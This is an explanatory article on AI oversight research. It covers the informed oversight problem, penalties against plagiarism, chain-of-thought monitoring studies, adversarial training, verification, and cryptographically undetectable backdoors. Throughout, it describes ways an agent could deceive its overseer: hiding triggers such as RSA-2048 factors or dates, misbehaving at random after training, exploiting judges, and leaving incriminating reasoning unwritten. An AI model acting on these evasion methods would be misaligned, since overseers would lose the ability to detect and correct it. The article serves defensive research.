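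The definition depends on who the observer is. If the observer knows a fact that the overseer doesn't, the overseer can't meet the requirement. Christiano's example is that Google's engineers might believe that their AI serves a user's interests reasonably well while the user, who has different beliefs, disagrees. Dominance also gives the observer only a justified expectation, so an agent's plan to trick the overseer might work even though the observer has no reason to expect it to.

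Christiano acknowledges a further difficulty with how the agent is selected, which is that a search through many computations may find one that tricks the overseer. He therefore requires the overseer to be better informed than the whole process, including the search. This requirement matters for reward hacking because an agent can learn to exploit a judge without knowing that it is doing so. In the experiments by Lyu and colleagues, training reinforced worthless answers, such as a lone bracket, because the judge accepted them. The training history contained evidence of the judge's weakness, even if no single copy of the agent had worked it out. A judge that grades each answer separately has no access to that evidence, but an overseer that could see the run's history might notice that brackets were becoming more common as the ratings rose.

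### A very large gap or a view of the agent's thinking

Christiano has two hopes for making the overseer well enough informed. One is that the overseer could be so much more capable than the agent that it would think of anything relevant the agent had thought of. In the tram example, the overseer would survey all the possible routes itself, so its evidence would include whatever the agent had found.

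Doing this could require an overseer far stronger than the agent. In the earlier example, a team of 20 copies that think for two seconds each oversees an agent that thinks for two seconds, so the team has 40 seconds in total. If the agent could have spent its two seconds on any one of 1,000 lines of thought, and the overseer doesn't know which, repeating them all would take 2,000 seconds. The team might find a shortcut that covers many of them at once, but its greater total thinking time doesn't guarantee one.

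The other hope is to let the overseer see the agent's thinking, so that the overseer has to follow only the agent's own line of thought. If the overseer could see the survey that placed the agent in world 3, it would rate the tram at 0 and the buses at 0.6, and the agent would pick the buses. In the Sudoku example, the agent could give the overseer its complete solution to check. A comment on the Arbital page notes that the agent is easy to motivate here, because showing its work improves its rating. But the agent has no such motive to reveal that it chose the soft route.

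With this access, the overseer might not have to be much stronger than the agent. In *Towards formalizing universality*, Christiano was mainly interested in overseers only slightly more powerful than the computation they judge. He suggested giving the overseer tools to interpret what a neural network is doing and relate its behaviour to its training data. He also suggested training the overseer's assistants alongside the network, so that they share its internal workings throughout training. He thought none of these would plausibly be enough without some additional mechanism.

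## What the agent may know that a stronger overseer does not

The oversight lemma fails when the agent knows something about an action that the overseer doesn't. The *informed oversight problem* is how to make sure the overseer knows it too.

In each training step, the agent A receives an input x and produces an output y = A(x). The overseer sees both and gives a rating B(x, y). The output's true value, U(x, y), is the rating the overseer would give if it knew everything relevant. Training adjusts the agent to raise B, while the developers want an agent that makes U as high as its abilities allow. These aims coincide if B is an efficient estimate of U, as defined in the previous section, so that the agent can't predict which way the rating is wrong for any output it might choose.

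A more capable overseer will usually make smaller errors on average, but this condition must hold for every output. It fails if the agent knows that even one output is bad and expects the overseer to overrate it. If that output also scores higher than honest work, training rewards the agent for finding it.

### A copy is easier to make than to spot

The standard example is plagiarism. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems* (Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues) describes a system that learns to write novels from a collection of human ones. Even if the system is much less intelligent than the person who grades it, it can reword an existing novel until a text search finds nothing. The grader would easily see the copying with both books side by side, but might miss it with only the new one.

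Without the source, the overseer has to infer the copying from the text alone. It could do so if it knew the agent well enough to tell that it couldn't have written the book unaided, or if it knew the world's novels well enough to recognise a plot under new wording. Either might take an overseer much smarter than the agent. The agent doesn't need this knowledge, because it knows which book it started from.

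Suppose the library holds a million books. An overseer with the working time of 1,111 people, like the team in the earlier example, might compare the agent's novel with 1,111 books, which would give it about a 0.1% chance of opening the one the agent copied. Another round of amplification might let the overseer read ten times as much, but by then it would be judging a more capable agent, which may be better at rewording what it copies.

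Christiano also studied a toy model in which the overseer cannot recognise a copy by its style. The agent and the overseer can both query an *oracle*, a black box that turns each short string of digits into a long, random-looking one. The only way to learn the output for a given input is to query the oracle. The agent's task is to produce a fresh random string, and the overseer wants to give a low rating to any string that the agent got from the oracle.

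If the oracle accepts inputs of 20 binary digits, there are 1,048,576 possible inputs. The agent can cheat with one query, by picking an input and submitting the oracle's reply. An overseer with a thousand times the agent's resources can make a thousand queries, which gives it about a 0.1% chance of trying the same input. It can't improve those odds by choosing its queries cleverly, because the oracle's replies have no pattern. Yet if the agent revealed its input, the overseer could confirm the cheating with one query.

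Taylor and colleagues make the same point about hidden messages. An overseer without the key may be unable to distinguish them from ordinary noise, no matter how intelligent it is.

Real plagiarism is easier to detect than plagiarism in the oracle model. A stolen novel may be suspiciously good, and an overseer built from copies of the previous agent knows roughly what such an agent can write by itself. But original work can also be unexpectedly good, because training is meant to improve the agent's work.

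### How much detection makes copying unprofitable

The overseer doesn't have to catch every copy. It only has to catch enough that the agent does better by working honestly. Suppose that an undetected copy earns the agent 1, honest work earns 0.6, and a detected copy costs it a penalty P. If the overseer detects a copy with probability d, the average reward for copying is

(1 − d) − dP

Copying stops paying when this falls below 0.6, which happens when P is greater than 0.4/d − 1:

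| Chance of detection, d | Copying stops paying when P is above |
|---|---|
| 40% | 0 |
| 10% | 3 |
| 1% | 39 |
| 0.1% | 399 |

The overseer has to catch more than 40% of copies if a caught agent only loses the reward, but just 1% if the agent also receives a penalty above 39. In theory, a large penalty can therefore substitute for a large capability gap.

William Saunders built a proposal on this idea in *Improbable Oversight, An Attempt at Informed Oversight*. The developers first find a method that detects forbidden actions with a probability above zero. They set the penalty in inverse proportion to that probability, so that any action the agent knows is forbidden has a negative expected reward. In the example, the penalty must be above 1/d − 1, which is 99 when the overseer detects 1% of copies. The developers don't need to know how much honest work earns, as long as it earns more than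 zero. Saunders quotes Jeremy Bentham, who argued in 1789 that a punishment should grow as it becomes less certain.

To detect plagiarism, the overseer draws a few books at random from the library and compares them with the agent's work. For the oracle, it tries a random input. In both cases, a lucky draw gives the overseer the fact it lacked, and it can easily do the rest. Saunders calls such a fact a piece of *advice*, and the proposal assumes that the pool of advice always contains at least one piece that would expose a forbidden action.

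This is a strong assumption outside a library. Saunders suggests sampling locations in a record of the agent's memory, in the hope that misbehaviour leaves a sign in at least one. If only one location in a million holds a sign and the overseer checks a single location, the penalty would have to be about a million times the reward for a successful copy. Another suggestion is to draw advice from all possible strings up to some length. Most would be gibberish, but Saunders notes that a few might convince the overseer that safe actions are forbidden.

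Even a low rate of false accusations can make penalties much less useful. Suppose the overseer detects 1% of copies but also wrongly penalizes 0.5% of honest work. The penalty must now be above about 79 before honest work earns more than copying. At that level, honest work earns an average of only 0.2, down from 0.6, so an agent that could earn 0.3 by handing in something dull and obviously original would do that instead. If the overseer penalizes honest work as often as it catches copies, no penalty helps, because raising it lowers the average earnings from both equally.

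The agent may also be unsure whether its own work is forbidden. Saunders imagines an agent that hasn't had time to read the whole library and has to write about either Shakespeare or an obscure blog post. Because so many people have written about Shakespeare, the agent might reproduce someone's argument by accident. It therefore picks the blog post, even if an essay on Shakespeare would be more useful. Worse, if two essays are equally likely to be accidental copies, the agent prefers the one whose copying would be harder to detect.

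Saunders's remedy is to set the penalty separately for each case. If an essay is forbidden with probability q and the penalty is c/d, the expected penalty is

q × d × c/d = qc

The chance of detection, d, cancels out, so the agent gains nothing by making its offences harder to find, and its expected penalty depends only on how likely it is to commit one. But the developers would need to know d for each essay, which Saunders calls unrealistic. He suggests using a low estimate. If the developers assume 0.1% when the truth is 1%, the penalty is ten times larger than necessary and the agent becomes too cautious. Assuming 1% when the truth is 0.1% is more dangerous, because with a penalty of 99, copying still earns 0.9 on average.

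Saunders also assumes that the agent correctly models how the overseer gives rewards, but an agent that learns only from experience may not. If the overseer catches 1% of copies, an agent that copies 50 times has about a 60% chance of never being penalised, and all its experience would then favour copying. Training would have to last long enough to include several penalties, or the agent would have to understand the rule in advance.

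Some training methods would cancel the effect of making a penalty larger. Lyu and colleagues used one in their experiments that compares eight attempts at a problem and rescales their rewards by how widely they vary. If seven attempts earn 1 and the eighth is a detected copy, the eighth gets a weight of about −2.5 whether its penalty is 39 or 39,000, because a larger penalty also widens the spread. The other seven, including any undetected copies, get about 0.35 each. Developers who wanted to rely on rare, severe penalties would need a method that preserves their size.

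Even if all of this works, an action may do damage before the overseer detects it. Penalties can discourage an agent from copying novels, because a few copied novels during training do little harm. They are less useful against an act that would do unacceptable harm even once.

### Asking the agent to show its reasons

Checking would be much easier if the agent supplied the missing fact. Christiano suggested training the agent to produce a report with each action to help the overseer evaluate it. For a novel, the report might list the books that the agent drew on. Taylor and colleagues would like the report to be as informative as possible, even when the information lowers the novel's rating, as naming a copied book would. They find it unclear what form a report should take in general. A list of sources reveals plagiarism but not a hidden message, and a form designed to reveal both might miss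 another kind of misbehaviour that nobody had thought of.

The agent also needs a reason to fill in the report honestly. Christiano considered rewarding the sum of two scores, one for how good the action looks to the overseer and another for how informative the report is. Saunders explains in *Informed Oversight through Generalizing Explanations* that this fails because, when a good explanation would lower the action's rating, the agent either withholds it or chooses actions for how well it can explain them, whether or not they are good.

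Suppose the agent has these options:

| | Rating | Informativeness |
|---|---|---|
| Copy and conceal the source | 1 | 0 |
| Copy and name the source | 0 | 0.5 |
| Work honestly and list sources | 0.6 | 0.2 |

Adding the scores gives 1 for copying and concealing it, 0.5 for copying and confessing, and 0.8 for honest work, so the agent chooses the first. If the developers triple the weight on informativeness, the totals become 1, 1.5 and 1.2, and the agent copies a book in order to confess it. If they double the weight, all three totals are 1. No weight makes honest work score higher than both alternatives. With other numbers, a range of weights might work, but the developers would have to find it without knowing which novels are copies.

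Saunders proposes an overseer that remembers every explanation the agent has given. It uses them to rate each new action before reading that action's explanation, which it rewards only for what it adds to the earlier ones. The first time the agent finds a way to disguise a copied novel, its best move is to use the trick and explain it, since the novel and the explanation both score highly. The second time, the overseer recognises the trick, so neither earns much. The agent has no reason to save the trick for later, because training treats each action as a separate episode and the agent aims only to do well in the current one.

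The explanation has to help the overseer with more than one case. Admitting "I copied this book" wouldn't do that, but an account of how the agent disguises its sources might expose a whole class of copies. Saunders admits that an agent may be able to carry out a trick long before it can explain it well, and the overseer can't detect the trick until then. Each type of explanation also earns a high reward only once, so the agent gets little practice at producing it. The proposal doesn't help with tricks that have no general explanation.

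### Why seeing the same data may not be enough

In iterated amplification, the overseer can look at everything the agent looks at and has more computing time. In an online exchange with Christiano, the computer engineer Wei Dai therefore questioned why informed oversight should be a separate problem. If the overseer doesn't understand the rationale for an action, it can give the action a low rating. This may reduce the agent's performance, but the next round of amplification can make up for the loss. If this rule is too strict, the agent can add an explanation for the overseer to use as a hint.

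Christiano replied that many actions work for reasons that are very hard to discover. An overseer that approves only what it fully understands will reject them, and its agent will fall behind agents whose developers are less careful. More amplification might eventually let the overseer understand these actions, but by then the competing agents will have found others that are even harder to understand. He also questioned whether an overseer could apply the rule at all, because any real action has some consequences that the overseer understands and many that it doesn't.

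The overseer could instead judge by results. Christiano's example is an agent that defends a computer network and earns a high reward whenever there seems to have been no attack. The agent looks for actions that will lead the overseer to conclude there was no attack. It can do this by protecting the network, or by undermining whatever would have revealed an attack. The overseer may see every bit that crosses the network and still not understand what is happening.

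Dai then suggested that the agent's advantage might be a kind of memory. Training has adjusted the agent over many examples, while the overseer starts afresh with each action. If so, the developers could give the overseer the training data too. Christiano agreed that access to the data is a reason to think informed oversight is possible, but not that it is easy. Training makes many small adjustments to the agent, each of which makes successful behaviour more likely, and the agent can pick up complicated regularities along the way. The overseer works through explicit questions and answers, and may not find every regularity in the data that the agent has absorbed.

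Rohin Shah, later lead author of Google DeepMind's safety plan, described an agent that searches all possible plans for one that serves a malicious goal and looks good to the overseer. It then presents the plan with an ordinary explanation. Giving confusing actions low ratings won't stop this agent, because its plans aren't confusing. Shah thought this would be very unsafe if the agent were much more powerful than the overseer, but was unsure what would happen if the overseer were more powerful.

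Dai objected that further training should remove such an agent. A similar agent that cares slightly more about looking good and slightly less about the malicious goal would earn higher ratings, so training should move towards it, and eventually the malicious goal should disappear. Shah agreed that this holds in theory but said that reinforcement learning doesn't guarantee it in practice, since it doesn't reliably find the best agent. The tram routes in the previous section show another way Dai's argument could fail, because always picking the bad route didn't lower the agent's ratings.

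Dai also rejected Shah's comparison with lobbyists and spies, who deceive politicians and counterintelligence officers partly because they have more time and information. An amplified overseer has more of both than the agent. Shah accepted that the comparison was imperfect. He worried less because he had a detailed story of how things would go wrong than because he lacked an argument that they would go right. The exchange seems to have ended without such an argument. Dai had shown that a stronger overseer with the same data is much better placed than a human facing a superintelligence, but neither Christiano nor Shah could say why it would know *everything* relevant that the agent knows.

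### Universality

Christiano later tried to define exactly what the overseer would have to know. An overseer is *universal* if its beliefs dominate any beliefs that an observer could reasonably attribute to a computation of up to a certain complexity. Dominance, as defined in the previous section, means that the observer would trust the overseer's estimates even after learning what both the overseer and the computation believe. Here the definition also has to cover computations that don't state beliefs, such as a neural network that only outputs moves or ratings.

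*Towards formalizing universality* lists several ways of ascribing beliefs to a computation. An observer can ask it questions and take the answers at face value. Or the observer can assume that the computation is pursuing some goal and work out what it must believe for its behaviour to make sense. If a chess program gives up a pawn to gain time, one might conclude that it believes the time is more valuable. The observer can also ask how the output depends on the facts. If a program outputs 1 for a number, but would have output 0 if the number had been composite, one can say that it knows the number is prime.

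These methods can give different results for the same computation, and Christiano doesn't try to decide which is correct. A universal overseer has to do at least as well as the beliefs that any reasonable method would ascribe to the computation. An agent that copied a novel might report that its work is original. But if its text would have been different had the novel been different, one can say that the agent knows what is in the novel, and the overseer would then have to know it too.

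No fixed overseer can do this for every computation, so Christiano lets the overseer grow with the computation it judges. He hoped the overseer would need only a constant multiple of the computation's budget. If universality held with a constant multiple, a fixed capability gap could suffice in every round. If the necessary multiple kept growing, each round would need a larger gap than the last.

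To illustrate what universality would provide, Christiano describes an agent that designs a computer with a backdoor through which an attacker could take over the machine. If the agent has good grounds to expect the backdoor to work, a universal overseer knows about the backdoor. The agent might still succeed by luck, for instance by relying on an assumption that the overseer considers silly but that turns out to be true.

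The overseer doesn't have to understand every detail of how the agent works. Christiano compares this to linear regression, which fits a straight line to data. Running a regression is much easier than choosing the line by hand, but the fitted line probably contains no information that the person who ran it lacks. A neural network is a harder case because its internal steps may depend on facts that never appear in its output.

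How hard the task becomes depends on how the agent reasons. Christiano considers programs that developers find by searching for whatever best predicts a set of past answers:

- *Deduction.* The program draws conclusions from a few general rules. The overseer can follow the same steps, see that the rules account for the past answers, and come to trust the rules and what follows from them.
- *Simulation.* The program predicts events in a room by simulating every atom. If two people are in the room, the simulation implies a great deal about them, but the overseer has to work out which atoms correspond to which person and what their movements mean.
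- *Alien reasoning.* The program fills a large table with numbers by solving an optimisation problem, then reads off one entry as its forecast. The other entries may encode accurate beliefs about the world, but nothing labels them, and an argument for why the method works could be much longer than the method itself.

In the harder cases, Christiano hopes that the overseer can search for an interpretation that explains both why the program follows its rules and why its forecasts are good. Finding one might not be much harder than finding the program was. He calls this discussion speculative. He worries less about agents that deliberately design other agents than about opaque computations that simply work, because an overseer that understands the designer's reasons can use them to understand the design.

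A record of correct answers doesn't guarantee that a program will tell the truth when the overseer can't check, though it is often sensible to assume that it will. A program that pursues its own goals might tell the truth to earn trust that it can exploit later, and its past answers would look the same as an honest program's. To tell the two apart, the overseer has to know something about what is happening inside the program.

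### What written reasoning reveals

Many current language models write out their reasoning, usually called a *chain of thought*, before they answer, which gives an overseer some of this inside view. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) distinguishes reasoning that developers elicit by asking an ordinary model to explain itself from the reasoning of models trained to think at length before answering. Elicited reasoning faces the same pressure to look helpful and harmless as any other output, so it resembles the reports that Christiano proposed. The reasoning of models trained to think at length can be part of the computation that produces the answer. If a model needs to write down its intermediate steps, it needs to do so whether or not they make it look good.

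According to the paper, an automated monitor that reads a model's reasoning could reliably detect flagrant misbehaviour if models keep reasoning in ordinary language and the most dangerous behaviour requires extended reasoning. Even then, the written reasoning would be an incomplete record, much as one layer of a neural network holds only part of what leads to a prediction.

*A Pragmatic Way to Measure Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (2025) proposes two measures. *Legibility* is whether a person can read and follow the reasoning, and *coverage* is whether the reasoning contains everything the model needed to reach its final output. Human readers provide only a lower bound, because a more capable monitor, perhaps an amplified overseer, might follow reasoning that a person can't. Neither measures *faithfulness*, which is whether the text reflects how the model reasoned. They also don't detect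 when a model plans a safe response and then produces a harmful one.

These conditions fit some kinds of misbehaviour better than others. An agent working out a long plan to hide a backdoor probably has to write some of the plan down. But it may be able to reproduce a book from memory without reasoning about it, so its written reasoning could be complete and still not mention the source.

Experiments with misleading hints give a rough idea of how much a reader would miss. Researchers add a hint to a question, find the cases in which it influenced the model's answer, and check whether the model acknowledged the hint. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* (2026) tested open-weight reasoning models this way. A monitor that read only the final answers missed 55.4% of the cases in which the model acknowledged the hint in its reasoning. For two of the models, it missed more than 90%. Only 0.5% of cases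 had an acknowledgement in the answer but not in the reasoning. In 11.8% of the influenced cases, the model mentioned the hint in neither place.

An overseer that reads the reasoning would therefore find an acknowledgement in nearly nine cases out of ten. In the plagiarism calculation, that detection rate would remove the incentive to copy without any extra penalty. But a model has little to gain from not mentioning a hint, while an agent whose overseer penalises what it reads would get more reward by leaving out the incriminating part. Rewarding the agent for how its reasoning looks brings back the problem with reports. An overseer can reduce this pressure by keeping the reasoning out of the rating and using it only to raise an alarm, but then it can't use the reasoning directly to correct the agent's incentives.

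The 11.8% of cases are a different concern because they occurred without any such pressure. *Why Models Know But Don't Say* cites work that found models committing to an answer before they write any reasoning, and suggests that monitors may have to examine the network's internal activity to catch such cases.

Newer systems may also give an overseer less to read, because some researchers are developing *latent* reasoning, in which the model carries its intermediate steps forward as lists of numbers instead of words. *Does Out-of-Sight Equal Out-of-Mind in CoT Monitorability?* (2026) points out that an overseer can then no longer inspect the reasoning directly. The paper says it is unclear whether existing methods for decoding these internal states recover what written reasoning would have revealed. Like the experiments on written reasoning, it uses reliance on a hint as its test.

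Distillation can also hide the agent's reasoning from the overseer. Developers could require the agent to write out its reasoning, but it would then lose some of the speed they distilled it for. If the agent answers immediately, the overseer has only the answer and the network that produced it.

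## Finding the rare inputs on which the agent would misbehave

Even if informed oversight works, so that the overseer knows everything relevant about each answer it examines, it can still miss misbehaviour in answers it doesn't examine. For example, an agent that gives honest transport advice except when a question names one particular contractor will pass every check until someone asks about that contractor.

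Christiano thought a strong overseer could realistically recognise a malign failure if it saw both the input and the agent's output. Training could then aim for an agent that never produces an output the overseer would judge catastrophic. But someone must also find the inputs that lead to such outputs, or establish that there are none. Christiano considered this problem one of the most likely reasons that aligning AI systems built with current methods might be impossible.

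Being stronger than the agent helps the overseer more with recognising a failure than with finding one. Once the overseer has the biased advice in front of it, it has to judge only a single recommendation, and a team of copies can divide that work, with one checking the cost estimate while another looks up who owns the land. But the overseer first has to find the question that triggers the advice, out of all possible questions. In a blind search, each extra yes-or-no detail that the trigger depends on doubles the number of possibilities, so ten extra details cancel out a thousandfold increase in the overseer's speed.

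### How an agent could hide its trigger

An agent can avoid detection by misbehaving only under a condition that is easy to check but hard to produce. In *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment*, Hubinger gives an example from Christiano that uses RSA-2048, a 617-digit number published as a mathematical challenge, whose two prime factors nobody has yet found. An agent could behave well until its input contains those factors. The agent can check them with one multiplication, but an overseer would have to factor RSA-2048 to test the agent on such an input. If someone publishes the factors years later, the agent may well come across them.

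The trigger could also be a date. An agent trained on web text might infer from a recent date that training is over. A tester can write a false date into a question, but may not be able to invent a convincing record of events that haven't happened yet.

An agent that can't tell training from deployment could still misbehave at random and hope that its first lapse comes after training. Suppose it behaves acceptably with probability *p* at each step, through *n* steps of training and *m* steps of deployment. It gets what it wants if it behaves throughout training and then misbehaves at least once, which has the probability

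pⁿ(1 − pᵐ)

The agent does best when pᵐ = n/(n + m). It then succeeds 25% of the time if training and deployment are equally long, and 3.5% if training is ten times as long as deployment. Long training therefore gives some protection against an agent that misbehaves at random, but none against one that recognises when training has ended.

### Adversarial training

In *adversarial training*, an adversary, which can be a person or another model, searches for inputs on which the current agent will fail. The overseer judges the agent's responses, and the developers train the agent on the failures. This produces a corrected agent and a list of the failures found. A stronger overseer can supply both a more resourceful adversary and a more reliable judge.

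However fast the overseer searches, some failures may always remain. Christiano illustrated this by supposing that finding the Nth failure takes 2ᴺ seconds. The tenth then takes 17 minutes, the twentieth 12 days and the thirtieth 34 years. An amplified overseer that searches 1,024 times as fast would find only ten more failures in the same time, with the thirtieth taking 12 days and the fortieth 34 years. Christiano expected the world to be far more complex than any training procedure, so an agent in use would fail in ways its developers could not have found.

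In 2022, Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, trained a classifier to reject story continuations in which someone gets hurt. The classifier's failures were fairly easy to recognise, because people could usually tell whether a sentence described an injury, but they were harder to find. Finding one by labelling ordinary samples would have taken about 30,000 samples and cost around $10,000. Contractors who used software to help them rewrite sentences found one every 13 minutes, for about $8 each.

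After training on several thousand of these examples, the classifier was harder to fool, but the same contractors could still find a new one in 26 minutes. Its estimated failure rate on ordinary samples fell from 0.003% to 0.002%, with large error bars. The researchers later described their first account of these results as too positive.

Adversarial training can also make misbehaviour harder to find. Hubinger and colleagues at Anthropic (2024) trained language models to misbehave only when a trigger appeared, then tried to remove the behaviour with standard safety training. Adversarial training sometimes taught the models to recognise their triggers more precisely, so they stopped misbehaving on the inputs that testers tried but still misbehaved when the real trigger appeared. This could give developers a false impression of safety.

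Rohin Shah raised a more general doubt in reply to Christiano. An adversary has to find every way the agent could fail, because a single missed failure could be enough for a catastrophe. Shah thought it plausible that an adversary with enough extra information could find them all, but very hard for anyone to *know* that it had.

### Verification against a slow overseer

*Verification* tries to prove that no bad input exists. Developers supply the agent and a *specification*, a precise rule for telling acceptable outputs from unacceptable ones. If verification succeeds, it produces a certificate that the agent obeys the rule on every possible input.

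The certificate can cover every input without anyone checking them one by one. Suppose a question has 20 yes-or-no features, giving 1,048,576 possible questions, and each feature can add to a score for how harmful the agent's answer is. If no feature can add more than 0.04, the total can't exceed 0.8, so a single sum proves that every answer stays below a danger level of 1.

If each feature could add 0.06, the sum would be 1.2 and the proof would fail. The agent might still be safe, because some of the features may never occur together. Christiano described verification as making the adversary's job easier by allowing it attacks that aren't possible in reality. If this adversary can't succeed, no real attack can. It is difficult to allow enough extra attacks to make the proof short without allowing so many that safe agents fail verification.

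Large neural networks are much harder to bound than a sum of 20 numbers. Christiano thought developers could make this easier by training the agent to be easy to verify and checking only a property that it satisfies by a comfortable margin. He was more worried about the specification, because nobody can write down a precise rule for good transport advice.

The developers could replace the rule with a trained model of the overseer's judgements, and verify that the agent never produces an output that this model would classify as catastrophic. The model can be far slower than the agent, because they don't need to run it once the agent is deployed. Amplification could then extend the guarantee from one round to the next. The developers would combine a trusted model of the human with copies of a verified agent to get a trusted model of the next overseer, which they can use to verify the next agent.

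The chain still needs a trustworthy start. To get one, Christiano suggested restricting the first round to a small range of questions, using weaker models in that round, or replacing the human with a simple, explicit set of reasoning rules.

Shah accepted that this could work in theory but expected it to take a great deal of computation. Most verification methods depend on fast, unlimited access to the specification, but an amplified overseer is slow. The overseer's judgements would also have to extend somehow to every possible input. Christiano replied that running the overseer takes only somewhat more computation than running the agent, so using it should add only somewhat to the computation needed for verification.

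Shah then argued that the number of queries is the larger problem. He expected a worst-case guarantee to take orders of magnitude more queries than training, and the ratio to get worse in more complex environments. Christiano wasn't convinced that this holds in general. Learning to plan a transport system may use almost all of an agent's capacity, while avoiding catastrophe may be easy enough that some acceptable model lies close to any given one. In that case, verification might not require many additional queries. Neither offered a calculation for a realistic model.

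### Inspecting the agent's internals

The overseer could also study the agent's internal workings during training. Given the network and a record of its activity on training questions, the overseer would describe the conditions under which the agent would misbehave. Once the overseer understands a possible failure, the developers can create examples of it and train the agent on them.

Christiano argued that a malign failure has to use parts of the model that were active in training. If so, the agent must in some sense have been testing for the trigger during training. An agent that favours one contractor has to look for that contractor's name in ordinary questions to notice when it appears. An overseer could find this check without guessing the name. In the RSA-2048 case, the overseer might notice that the agent multiplies pairs of large numbers for no apparent reason.

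Shah first took this argument to assume that an agent can't act intelligently outside the situations it trained on. Christiano replied that he didn't assume this, because a part of the agent that was active in training may do something different later. Shah then found the argument clearer, but still expected inspection to improve safety without guaranteeing it, since nobody could show that the tools reveal every possible failure in a form the overseer understands.

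A stronger overseer matters most for this method. Christiano thought that deeply understanding a model's thinking probably requires being much smarter than the model. Researchers currently inspect models whose tasks are within the researchers' own abilities, and amplification might keep the tasks of more capable models within the overseer's abilities.

However, fixing the failures that inspection finds can make inspection less reliable. If developers keep removing the failures that the overseer understands, training may leave only those it doesn't understand. Christiano therefore advised developers who weren't confident in their methods to treat one potential catastrophe as a near miss and seriously rework the project.

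### Letting the amplified agent inspect itself

Hubinger (2020), in *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI*, fitted these checks into iterated amplification in two ways.

In *intermittent oversight*, the agent learns to imitate a fixed overseer for a while. Before the developers replace that overseer with a newer one, the amplified agent searches the agent for deceptive or catastrophic behaviour, using adversarial attacks and tools for inspecting its internals. If it finds a fault, the developers can fix it or start again. This schedule ensures that the amplified agent is at least as strong as anything the agent has learned to imitate.

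Hubinger notes that the agent may still end up stronger than what it imitated, because it can learn a more compact way to reach the same answers. Even a weaker agent might hide its deception successfully if hiding is easier than detecting. He expects the relative difficulty of the two to depend heavily on the inspection tools. The timing of inspections also matters, because an agent that becomes deceptive between inspections may obscure its reasoning before the next one.

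*Relaxed adversarial training* makes the inspection part of the training signal. At every step, the agent learns both to imitate the overseer and to lower the overseer's estimate of how likely the agent is to behave catastrophically. Ideally, this keeps the agent from ever becoming deceptive. But the agent may instead learn to look safe to the overseer, with internal workings too tangled for the inspection tools to reveal its faults. Intermittent oversight creates less pressure to do this because the agent doesn't train on the result of each inspection.

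Either version might look for a simpler property that rules out deception. Hubinger suggests *myopia*, meaning that an agent picks its answer by a fixed standard, such as closeness to the overseer's answer, rather than by the answer's consequences. A myopic agent has no reason to behave well now in order to misbehave later. The overseer might be able to confirm that the agent is myopic even if it can't recognise every form of deceptive planning.

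The overseer could also search the agent's training history for the point where a fault first appeared. If the developers keep 1,000 saved versions and the current one is faulty, the overseer can inspect the middle version, discard the half of the history that can't contain the change, and repeat. After about ten inspections, it will have found the first faulty version, provided that it recognises the fault whenever it is present and that the fault persists once it has arisen. The developers can then go back to the version before that one and train differently.

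### Describing an input that nobody can write down

Relaxed adversarial training is called "relaxed" because the adversary only has to describe an input on which the agent would fail, rather than produce one. Hubinger calls the description a *pseudo-input*. For example, the adversary can write "an input that contains the factors of RSA-2048" even though it can't find those factors. The overseer then studies the agent to estimate what it would do with such an input.

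Some descriptions would make the agent's task impossible. If the adversary could propose "whatever inputs would make the agent want to kill everyone", no agent could pass. Christiano wanted to exclude such descriptions. Hubinger instead lets the adversary propose anything and weights each description by how likely it is to apply. For a description α, the estimated risk is

P(an input fits α) × P(the agent misbehaves, given that the input fits α)

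The adversary looks for the description α that makes this product as large as possible. If the estimates are right, the product is the chance that an input both fits α and causes misbehaviour, so it can't exceed the agent's total risk. It equals the total risk when α covers every input on which the agent would misbehave.

Suppose one question in a million will contain the factors, and the overseer is 95% sure the agent would then misbehave. The estimated risk of misbehaviour is 0.95 in a million per question. Training can penalise the agent for this risk even if nobody has factored the number.

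The method moves the difficulty from the adversary to the overseer. Although the overseer can't produce the inputs, it needs a realistic picture of what the agent will meet in use and has to work out how the agent would respond. Hubinger gives a reason to think that working out the response is manageable. A condition that the agent doesn't know about or can't test for won't affect its behaviour, so the overseer can ignore it. An overseer built from copies of the agent should know about the remaining conditions, because the agent does.

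The overseer should also assume by default that the agent may be unsafe, so that an opaque agent can't pass simply because nobody found a fault in it. A good agent then has to be both acceptable and transparent enough for the overseer to confirm it, without losing too much ability. Hubinger considers this the most critical condition. He suggests making agents easier to understand through better inspection tools, training that rewards transparency, and designs that separate an agent's knowledge of the world from its objective. Even this wouldn't be enough if the agent is harmless now but would become deceptive with more time to think, because the overseer would also have to anticipate that change.

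Anthropic has tested a more limited version of the idea, which it calls abstractive red-teaming. The method searches for categories of user query, described in ordinary language, that reliably lead a model to violate its intended character. Like a pseudo-input, one description can cover many queries. However, testers must be able to produce queries in a category to confirm that it elicits violations, so the method wouldn't work for a model that misbehaves only when it sees the factors of RSA-2048.

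### Triggers that no efficient test can find

Results from cryptography show that some triggers cannot be found by any practical search. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a bank that pays a dishonest company to train a model for approving loans. The company plants a *backdoor*, a hidden mechanism that makes the model behave differently when an input contains a trigger. Anyone with the company's secret key can then get an application approved by changing a few digits in it.

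One version uses a digital signature, a code that anyone can check but only the holder of a secret key can produce. The model behaves normally unless the application carries a valid signature. If the bank can submit applications but not see inside the model, no efficient method will find even one application on which it behaves differently from an honest model. A method is efficient if its running time grows no faster than a fixed power of the problem's size.

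In another version, the bank can see the entire model and its training data. The company follows the agreed training procedure and tampers only with the random numbers it uses. For certain simple kinds of model, Goldwasser and colleagues prove that no efficient test can tell the tampered model from an honestly trained one. The proofs rest on standard assumptions that particular mathematical problems are hard to solve.

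These results still apply to an overseer with a thousand times the resources, because the company can use a longer key. The bank would still easily recognise the problem if someone showed it two almost identical applications with opposite verdicts.

A defender may do better by checking each input as it arrives than by certifying the model in advance. Christiano, Hilton and colleagues (2024) study this as a game in *Backdoor defense, learnability and obfuscation*. An attacker chooses an honest model, is then shown a randomly chosen trigger input, and builds a second model that differs from the honest one on the trigger but on at most a small fraction ε of all inputs. The defender receives either the honest model with an ordinary input or the altered model with the trigger, and has to say which.

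A defender with unlimited computing power can win with high confidence if ε, the chance that a random input gets an altered answer, is small enough. The defender trains several new models on small samples of the suspect model's answers, then takes a vote of their answers to the new input. If ε is one in a million, a sample of 10,000 answers has a 99% chance of containing no altered ones, so most of the new models learn the unaltered behaviour. If the vote disagrees with the suspect model's answer, the defender rejects the input. The more complex the class of models, the more samples each new model needs and the smaller ε has to be. For neural networks, ε has to be much smaller than roughly one divided by the number of parameters.

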